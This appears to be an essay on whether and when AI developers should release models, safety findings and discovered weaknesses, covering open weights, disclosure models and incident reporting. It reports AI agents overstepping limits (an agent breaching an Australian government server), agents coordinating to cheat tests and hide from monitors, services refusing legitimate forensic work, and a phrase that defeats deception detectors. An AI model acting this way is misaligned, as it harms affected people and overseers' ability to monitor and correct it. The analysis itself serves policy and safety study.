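On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open models, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. OpenAI's signature made the united front that Axios had described a few days earlier appear much weaker. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic did not sign.

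Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement from Anthropic, writing that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes him as calling models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He still thought powerful open models potentially carried more risk than closed ones, wherever they came from. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not address that risk, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China and action against large-scale distillation.

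The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Hardly anyone wanted to ban all open models, and Amodei's objection was to dangerous capabilities. The letter's signatories had reason to resist a vague limit, since nobody had yet agreed where to set it and the administration was still working out its safety standards for American models. The administration's voluntary framework for reviewing certain frontier models for cyber risk did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Most participants also had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open ones.

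People disagreed about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that month. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, called that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The record of fixes after Glasswing mostly supports Papadatos. Hugging Face and Mozilla have engineers who can act on a model's findings the same day, but most organisations that an attacker might target do not.

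## Whom does withholding delay?

Delangue and Papadatos were continuing an old argument in computer security about whether publishing a flaw helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) developed that argument into a general framework in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and applied it to AI research. They argue that the balance depends mainly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can use it to develop a fix.

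### Knowledge that attackers would get anyway

Publication doesn't help attackers who could have discovered the same thing or heard it from another attacker, or those who can't use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what the developer publishes. A new insight helps expert teams that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker teams, because experts could have written it from the paper. Weights help people who couldn't pay for the training.

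Mozilla fixed Firefox flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview, but it had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. A state hacking agency employs such researchers, so the model would mainly have saved it time in attacking Firefox, while a criminal gang without such researchers would have gained much more.

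Researchers often defend publishing a result by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this argument out of the decision and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise every laboratory can use the same excuse, as it can with the marginal-risk argument for open weights.

Disclosure helps defenders only if a fix exists and is cheap enough to deploy widely. Software usually meets both conditions, since a company can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, then deliver it through automatic updates. Physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole master-key system. Nuclear engineering is worse still, because the design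 of a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse exploited weaknesses that, like those in locks, are harder to fix than software flaws. They described criminals who had used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. That attack works because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Software that detects machine-made speech or text is of limited help, because attackers can use it to screen their own output. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would be bad for security in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, so publishing in those cases could still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

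Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion needs some revision for 2026, when hacking is one of the misuses that laboratories worry about most. A software patch stops a hacker, so this misuse has the kind of remedy they considered easy. But they were thinking of flaws that people found one at a time, and the programmers who write patches now receive far more reports than they can handle.

### A deadline for the vendor

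Computer security has long had a compromise between publishing a flaw at once and never publishing it, in which the finder tells the software's vendor, waits, and then publishes. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the length of the wait as something a public-interest body can set. The wait protects the vendor while it prepares a patch, and that length affects how quickly the vendor works and how good the patch is. A vendor without a deadline has little reason to hurry, but if the deadline is too short, the flaw becomes public before users can protect themselves.

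During the wait, an attacker may find the flaw independently. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models this as a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. In the game, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, secrecy protects users because disclosure would save the hacker the search.

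People applied this compromise to AI models before checking that it fitted. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped to replicate GPT-2, criticised OpenAI's delay, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month, which is much shorter. But those researchers wait for a particular patch. Nobody was writing a patch against machine-made propaganda in 2019, so it was unclear what OpenAI was waiting for, however long the delay.

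### Two searches for a substitute

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays a group only until it finds a substitute good enough for its purpose. A state agency or an organised criminal group can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a rival developer's release. A hospital's security team can lawfully do little except wait for the rival's release. Restriction might therefore delay the hospital longer than the people it is meant to stop.

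Commey gives each group a substitution rate, s for sophisticated adversaries and d for defenders. At a rate of 0.95 a year, a group that is still looking has the same chance of success every week, and the average wait is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. The rates for separate routes are added together. If theft alone would take five years on average (a rate of 0.2) and a suitable rival release alone would take 16 months (0.75), the combined rate is 0.95.

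From there it takes only a few steps to find out whom restriction favours:

1. Suppose a group finds a substitute after T years and keeps it from then on.
2. Later years count for less, at a discount rate r. Access from year T onwards is worth e^(−rT)/r discounted years, and access from the first day is worth 1/r.
3. T is random, so take the average over all its possible values. For adversaries this gives s / (r(s + r)). For defenders it gives d / (r(d + r)).
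4. The fraction s/(s + r) gets larger whenever s does. Adversaries therefore have more discounted access than defenders exactly when s is greater than d.

Commey's baseline values are s = 0.95, d = 0.70 and r = 0.35. Immediate release would give each group 2.86 discounted years of access. Under restriction, adversaries get 2.09 and defenders get 1.90, so adversaries lose 0.77 years and defenders lose 0.95. These are averages, and at the same rates defenders would still find a substitute before adversaries 42% of the time.

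Commey describes the mathematics as elementary, and step 4 is close to common sense, but it is still useful because people who say that restriction "buys time" rarely say for whom. It does not follow that the developer should release the model whenever s is greater than d, because release would still help adversaries, though less than it would help defenders.

The same rates determine how much release would add by a given date. After one year of restriction, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, so release would help defenders more. If defenders found substitutes faster than adversaries, with d = 1.5 and s = 0.2, 82% of adversaries and 22% of defenders would still have none, and release would add almost four times as much to adversaries. This assumes that the model is equally useful to both groups. If it is several times more useful for attack than for defence,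 release can help adversaries more even when they find substitutes faster.

Commey treats opportunistic attackers as a separate, third group. They don't steal weights or set up thousands of false accounts, so their substitution rate is close to zero and nearly everything they gain comes from release. Restriction can therefore be worthwhile because of this group, even if it barely slows a state agency.

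### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window helps only if the selected defenders have working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Let m be the defenders' deployment rate, which measures how fast they turn access into protection, and let t be the length of the window in years. In Commey's model the chance of success is

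m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that deployment happens before substitution. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of the two happens before the window closes.

With m = 2.5, s = 0.95 and a one-year window, the fraction is 0.72 and the bracket is 0.97, so the probability of success is about 0.70. With slow defenders and fast adversaries (m = 0.5, s = 4), the probability is about 0.11. Even an unlimited window would hardly help in this case, because the probability can't exceed m/(m + s), which is one in nine here.

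Very short windows fail instead because they leave too little time to repair other people's software. Z.AI planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even at the favourable speeds in the first example, two weeks gives a chance of only about 0.09. Z.AI said it would use the time to test and strengthen the model's controls, which is a more realistic aim for two weeks.

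### Four policies and 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey then compares four policies: controlled access to a hosted model, a defender-first window followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score is its benefits over time, minus harm, minus a one-off loss for irreversible consequences. Harm rises faster and faster as adversaries get further ahead of defenders.

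At the baseline values, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. The baseline is also just one set of assumptions, so Commey varied 13 of them together and recorded the best policy at each of 2,048 settings. The exercise used three sets of ranges, and the table gives results for the middle ("reference") set and the widest.

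| Policy | Share of settings where it is best, reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrow ranges, controlled access is best at only 7.7% of the settings. Its share quadruples with the wide ranges purely because the analyst allows more uncertainty. Commey used illustrative inputs and did not estimate them from data, so 43.6% is not the probability that open release with safeguards is right. The best policy's lead over the next is also negligible at many settings, including 118 of the 642 where the window is best.

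The changes in the shares are more informative than their size. The share for controlled access falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of adversary substitution rates to 12.9% in the fastest. It rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. The number of casual attackers that a release would create seems to matter more in this model than how quickly serious attackers find substitutes. The share for controlled access also drops from 31.5% to 6.5% as Commey increases the benefits of open release.

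Safeguards on open weights do well because Commey assumes that they deter casual attackers even though experts can remove them. In the baseline, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful for defence. The 62% looks high for a popular model, since casual attackers can download a version from which experts have already removed the safeguards.

The model's biggest omission, which Commey acknowledges, is any event that affects both groups at once. In the model, adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But one of the most important routes to a substitute is a rival's open release, which reaches everyone on the same day. If most substitution happens that way, s and d are nearly equal, and what matters is which group can use the AI model sooner. Commey tested a related case, in which both groups need time to start using newly released weights. In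 that case, immediate release with safeguards beat the window only if defenders were ready first.

Commey also leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, although outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the first day of Project Glasswing. Commey treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. Because the analysis starts from a finished AI model, it also leaves out any way a release speeds up rival laboratories.

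### Attackers, defenders and GLM-5.2

The security researcher Joshua Saxe made much the same argument about a real case in June 2026. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he complained that defenders had been denied the most advanced model, Mythos, just as attackers gained an open model close to the frontier that nobody could monitor. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who said hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. This is evidence of interest, but the article doesn't include a count of attacks.

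Saxe's comparison also makes the restriction on Mythos look a little worse than it should. GLM-5.2 was a poor substitute for Mythos, since AISI found that it only matched closed models released several months earlier. Defenders could also download GLM-5.2 as easily as attackers could.

Restrictions on leading models delayed a defender during an emergency in July, when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Commey recounts that it first tried leading models through commercial services, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. It then finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open model. The delay was probably short, but only because an open substitute existed. Hugging Face didn't name the services or measure how often they refused, so the case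 can't show how common the problem is.

### How often people find the same thing

Substitution is faster when different people tend to arrive at the same discovery, and AI models may be making that more common. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two papers on unclonable encryption, a way of using quantum physics to stop an eavesdropper from splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote one, and University of California professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai wrote the other. They submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart. Both papers proved that an efficient version exists without extra assumptions, and both credited the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released.

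Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month, and other researchers had already published essentially the construction that the model first proposed to Ananth and Sahai. The two teams used the model differently, with Ragavan redirecting it every two hours and Ananth and Sahai running it inside a system that proposes and criticises solutions. They still reached the same result about two weeks after the idea formed. Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier, so the new model was probably the deciding factor.

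This is a single case, and nobody knows how many other teams asked the model the same question without success. But it suggests that once a model is public, a result it can produce stays secret only until someone else asks the question that leads to it. For software the question is obvious, because anyone can ask a model to look for flaws in a popular program.

Glasswing's records, by contrast, suggest that outsiders rarely found the same flaws. In September the security company VulnCheck counted only two findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger, out of roughly 26,000, judging by VulnCheck's percentages. The count is weak evidence, because at most a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer who might recognise a duplicate, and attackers don't report what they find. The restriction itself may also have kept the count low, since few people outside Glasswing had a model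 as good as Mythos Preview for most of that period. Overlap could become much more common now that open models are catching up.

### The speed of attack and repair

After writing a fix, defenders still have to get it to users. In open-source software, the corrected code is usually public before users receive the update, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. This used to matter less because turning a fix into an attack took scarce experts a long time. The WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix in 2017. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that for 16 of 25 flaws, attackers needed a month or more to mount an attack.

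In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) timed Anthropic's models on the same task. Given 18 published fixes for part of Firefox, Mythos Preview produced its first working attack in just under an hour. Users would have waited 18 days for the release containing that fix, and the median wait across all 18 fixes was 19 days. The model also produced eight attacks on Windows, at about $2,000 each, in less than the roughly seven days Microsoft's automatic update service normally takes to reach 90% of the computers it manages. Xiao and colleagues tested the Firefox component outside the full browser, and a real attacker also has to find targets and avoid detection.

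*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) found that by October GLM-5.3, a freely available model, could carry out a similar attack on the full Firefox browser. Each attack cost only about $1,000, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole project, and similar attempts on Chrome failed at about the same total cost. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall, and a test of attacks alone couldn't settle that.

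A fix that sits in public code for three weeks before release can leave users worse off than an unpublished one. Mozilla has responded by moving its small releases from roughly monthly to weekly, which still leaves attackers several days to exploit a published fix.

Most open-source projects patch flaws far more slowly than Mozilla does. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The share was about 8% in September, by VulnCheck's count, and 12% in November.

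Adversaries waited about five months for a substitute for Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in late September that models with similar capabilities had arrived. Anthropic has an interest in presenting Glasswing's head start as real and open rivals as dangerous. Epoch's comparison puts GLM-5.3 slightly further behind than Anthropic does. Five months may overstate the delay for a state agency, which could have stolen or built a substitute earlier.

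With these figures, Commey's formula can be applied roughly. An average wait of five months makes s about 2.4 a year, two and a half times the baseline. If maintainers fix 12% of reported flaws in seven months, the repair rate m is about 0.23 a year. A one-year window would then protect a given open-source flaw with a probability of about 0.08. The true repair rate is higher because many of the flaws were reported late in the period. Doubling m raises the probability to 0.15, while doubling the window instead raises it only to 0.09.

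Commey recommends tying a defender-first window to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of important projects covered, rather than to a date. At these speeds, that could mean waiting years, long after adversaries have their substitute. A developer that wants its head start to protect open-source users would do better to fund the people who repair the software.

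## Should safety findings and discovered weaknesses be published in full?

People can fix a flaw only if they know about it. Similarly, a better way to catch a model lying protects the public only if the companies that build models learn how it works. But some safety results also help developers build more capable models, and others show attackers how to defeat a safeguard.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a safety method that made models more useful. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that score well. Safety researchers did much of the early work to make models follow people's wishes, and the method later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Publishing tests for deception creates a different problem, because a developer can train a model to pass them without making it more honest.

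### Private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studied the theory of making advanced AI safe, announced in its *2018 Update* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was looking for clearer basic concepts, and it thought nobody could tell in advance what a new concept would lead to. One might be like interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. This shows how large an error could be but doesn't make the computer faster. Another might be like probability theory, which people needed in order to discover modern machine learning. MIRI would have liked to spread the first kind as widely as possible, but the second might speed up dangerous AI.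 Since it could take years to tell them apart, MIRI preferred to wait before publishing.

MIRI also thought secrecy helped people think. Its researchers said they avoided ideas that might turn out to be dangerous when they expected to share everything, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. This is plausible, but the evidence is self-reported.

MIRI also argued that its half-formed ideas were not yet much use to outsiders. It compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the physics into a few equations. That may be right, but it weakens the first argument, because notes too confused to help a safety researcher are probably also too confused to help anyone build a stronger model.

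MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It thought it would be harder to recruit, raise money and get feedback, and that it would lose collaborators working on the same problems elsewhere. It still expected its own research to go faster overall.

The London start-up Conjecture wrote more detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the arrival of general AI. Staff label each project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while staff may discuss a private one within agreed groups. Any new project that could conceivably improve capabilities should normally start as secret.

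The lists are short because each added person makes a leak more likely. If each of n people keeps a secret with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them keep it is pⁿ. Conjecture calculated that a secret shared among 30 people has a 74% chance of being kept if each person is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable.

Conjecture's rules make it much easier to restrict access to a project than to make it public. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator normally has to agree. To make a private project public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Each additional member makes a leak more likely, but also makes unanimous agreement less likely. If five members each independently have an 80% chance of agreeing to publish, all five will agree only about 33% of the time.

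### Choosing the audience

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) argues that researchers should decide case by case. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out which calculations inside a model produce its behaviour. The paper favours publication unless it would advance capabilities more than safety, and describes how that could happen. An attempt to make a model easier to understand might also make it more efficient. A finding might give another team an idea for improving capabilities. Good tools for looking inside a model could also show developers sooner whether a change in training had worked.

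They knew of no interpretability project that had directly made a model more capable, although two capability papers took some of their motivation from Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a model that spot a repeated sequence and continue it. They didn't find the lack of direct examples very reassuring, because interpretability had not yet done much for safety either, and they expected better tools to help with both capabilities and safety.

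Chan later commented on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, a model design whose developers had credited interpretability work. Chan knew of no advance from interpretability that had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University site, instead argues that long study of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text) led to numerous fundamental improvements. The disagreement is partly about what counts as interpretability. The essay includes loose, exploratory analysis that any engineer might do, which seems to have produced useful results more often than formal work.

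Hobbhahn and Chan recommended choosing the audience for a result according to its risk. Researchers could send a sensitive result to a few trusted people, post a safer one on a forum where many readers care about safety, and submit the safest to a conference. A basic insight into how models work carries the most risk because it could change how everyone builds them, while one more example of a known mechanism carries very little. They also warned that a record of harmless papers is poor evidence that a major discovery will be safe to publish, since a few publications will probably do most of the good or harm.

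The researchers whose opinions they collected disagreed widely. Neel Nanda, who wanted interpretability to become a large field, opposed secrecy and thought the choice of project mattered more than the choice of audience. Nanda argued that a researcher whose result would do net harm if published should probably have worked on something else. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose reply appears in a later copy of the post, ideally wanted a large community that shared its research freely among its members but with no one else.

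### What secrecy costs

A closed group has fewer people to notice its mistakes. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same model behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. If either team had kept its work private, the other's explanation would have looked complete.

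Publication makes this kind of correction possible but does not ensure it, and openness has produced less checking than its defenders might hope. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie alone coded it, but the 95% confidence interval still puts the share of alignment papers citing any such check at no more than about 28%.

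Sharing results only in private drafts hurts newcomers more than established researchers. The drafts go to people the researchers already know and trust, so a student without connections may not learn that a result exists. Students also need publications to get noticed. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes related problems in biosecurity, including deference to senior people and difficulty deciding how much biological risk matters compared with AI, because a proper estimate requires concrete scenarios that people are reluctant to discuss.

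Sharing findings with a wider group of trusted researchers would reduce these drawbacks, but such a group is hard to build. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post wanted to keep research within a "local cluster". Another reader asked how that would work beyond a single organisation. The commenter replied that they mostly meant a single research group and had no better answer for independent researchers or small organisations. MIRI acknowledged that outsiders might waste time rediscovering what it kept to itself.

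### What became of the policies

In 2020 MIRI said that the research behind its secrecy policy had largely failed. By 2024 it had turned to policy work and public outreach. One reader who welcomed the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* agreed that technical work was very unlikely to make AI safe in time. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since the research was speculative from the start. But most of the research was never made public, so other researchers can't learn much from what went wrong.

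Conjecture planned to review its rules every quarter. Outsiders can't easily tell how well its staff kept secrets, because they can't count the secrets that never leaked.

Anthropic took a position closer to Hobbhahn and Chan's. According to a statement quoted in a LessWrong thread, *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, the company considers no research area automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviews difficult cases. A commenter complained that Anthropic had made less of its procedure public than Conjecture had. Anthropic has published a lot of interpretability research this way, but readers see only the papers that pass the review.

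### Navaie's four levels

Navaie proposes a scheme that would make such decisions visible. It separates the evidence for a safety claim from the material that could do harm. Drug companies similarly publish trial plans and side effects but not how to make the drug.

Suppose a laboratory builds a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags answers in which the model is hiding something. In tests, it catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The team then finds that adding a certain short phrase to a model's instructions makes the detector miss almost all deceptive answers. Three other companies already use similar detectors. The work also suggests a change to training that would cut costs by 10%.

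| Level | What Navaie's scheme releases | What the laboratory could release |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, evaluation programs, overall results and a summary of uncertainties | The detector, its test results and the code for repeating the tests |
| Public with redactions | The same material without the dangerous details, and a logged reason for the redaction | The fact that a phrase defeats the detector, and how often, but not the phrase |
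| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders on agreed terms | The phrase, to the three companies and to an outside team that tries to repeat the result |
| Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, and the material later | The phrase, to everyone, once the companies have fixed their detectors |

Parts of a finding can be disclosed at different levels, and a part's level can change. The redacted paper is important because a regulator who reads only that the detector catches 90% of deceptive answers will trust the detector too much, and the regulator doesn't need the phrase itself to correct that impression.

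The cheaper training method fits the scheme less well, because no repair will make a cost saving less useful to rivals. The only obvious time to release it is after they have found it themselves. Even from a note that the laboratory is withholding a training method, rivals could infer that work on detectors leads somewhere profitable. Conjecture would have kept quiet, because its policy treats some facts about what it is working on as hazardous. Navaie wants a public log entry for every restriction, but the entry needs to name only the category of material, such as "training details". That seems a tolerable compromise for a 10% saving, though perhaps not for a much larger one.

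The team might also want to hold back some of its test questions so that nobody can train a model to pass them. These questions are useful only while they stay private, so controlled access suits them better than delayed release.

Navaie requires a committee to complete a form for each restriction, stating who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, which protections are feasible, which level applies, and when the decision will be reviewed. If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. Its members sign the public log by name, and outsiders can challenge the decision. These rules belong to a wider code, for which the evidence so far is modest. Raters who scored eight papers against the code agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This shows that people can apply the scoring, but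 not that it makes anyone safer.

### Publishing an attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published in full a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the case for doing so was unusually strong. A digital signature scheme lets computers check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was a candidate in a US government contest to choose schemes that would resist quantum computers. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's designers included researchers from the university and from a Dutch mathematics institute.

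Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. The model identified a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited before. Earlier work had shown that such a symmetry would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

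Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. On 28 July it published the paper with working code and simultaneously notified the contest's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, and Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) reported that the scheme was no longer a candidate.

Nobody was using HAWK, so attackers could not use the code against anyone, and other researchers could run it to confirm the result. The contest exists to find such flaws before people depend on a scheme, and a vague warning would have left the judges and other cryptographers unable to check the claim. The private notice gave the designers a few weeks to study the attack and did the public very little harm.

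Mythos Preview also found an attack on a shortened version of the cipher LEA. Anthropic has given the main figures but is holding back the full results until it understands them better. The delay is reasonable, because two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in another of the model's attacks, on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES.

Publishing an attack on cryptography that people actually use would be much harder to justify. Anthropic raises this case and says answering it will require academia, government and industry. If the mathematics itself is broken, software companies have to replace the cipher in a huge number of products. Publishing immediately would expose users for a long time, but saying nothing would leave them relying on a cipher that someone else's model might soon break. Navaie's controlled access seems the best starting point, with the people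 who run standards and major software told first.

### Delay for repair and delay for reputation

Delaying publication can help with repair only if the people who can fix the weakness know about it. The delay should also end, for example when they have installed a fix or when a deadline passes. If the people affected don't know about the weakness, the delay leaves them exposed, whatever the company's reason for it.

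An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website shows the difference. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. On 19 June 2026 the agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

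OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

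For up to 54 days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. It then knew for at least 29 days before the agency did. During that time, another attacker could have used the flaw, which let anyone run commands on the server without a password. OpenAI may have needed some of those days to check its findings, but it could have warned the agency in August and published the details after the repair. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

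The Australian government was slow as well, and the messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. It was understandable that they wanted to explain the bad news in their own words, but that did nothing to fix the server.

OpenAI was slower still to tell the public about another incident. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents spent about two months using a little-visited programming site to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. When moderators started deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that its staff had found out and shut the agents down.

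OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. The European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. If the agents had already stopped, there was no obvious repair that required keeping the incident from the public. The site's moderators, at least, had good reason to want an explanation.

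OpenAI then began to publish incidents more regularly. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. The six cases were the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI disclosed four more a month later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) noted that the company had rated two of the newest cases "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

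Published reports of safety findings are useful to other developers, who can look for the same behaviour in their own agents. They are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company that never searches its old records will have nothing to publish. If readers treat a long list of findings as proof that a company's agents behave worst, companies will have a reason to stop looking for problems.

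### Results that embarrass someone

Developers can also hold back research that makes them look bad. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had left out of a public risk report. Sherwood News reported that, according to researchers, Google DeepMind had held back unflattering results about Google's own models, in addition to its six-month embargo on some papers.

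In the *Financial Times* investigation behind those claims, an employee also said that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company does not block papers about security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them, under a policy that gives the affected company a chance to fix the flaw first.

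Some evidence supports that reply. In November 2023, researchers from DeepMind and several universities published a way to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data, 90 days after telling OpenAI about it. But one published paper doesn't rule out that DeepMind blocked another, though both accounts in the newspaper come from unnamed sources.

Even if DeepMind warned OpenAI privately so that it could protect ChatGPT's users, blocking the paper would have left other developers with the same weakness unaware that they should look for it. The reported reason for withholding the paper would not be valid grounds under either Conjecture's policy or Navaie's form. Conjecture explicitly excludes reputational hazards, and Navaie's committee would have to name someone who could misuse the paper and explain how.

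## Who decides when a result moves to the next stage?

Navaie's committee, with its signed public log, is only a proposal. In practice, different people decide at each stage, and most of them work for the developer. Research managers usually decide whether a paper goes out, while safety and product leaders decide when customers can use a model. Governments have intervened in a few releases. Some results leak without anyone deciding to release them, as Stable Diffusion's weights and the draft announcement of Mythos did.

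### Papers

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, made six recommendations for common norms in publishing AI research. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work in papers and make it normal to discuss its possible consequences. It asked research leaders to look for bad consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who point them out. It asked conferences and journals to judge papers partly on how seriously the authors consider consequences, and to set up a separate review for risky papers.

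The organisation also listed several ways to time a release. A developer can wait until protections are in place, start with a weaker version, announce a date in advance, or wait for an outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result. OpenAI started with a weaker version of GPT-2, and DeepMind came close to announcing a date when it promised to release AlphaFold 3's code within six months.

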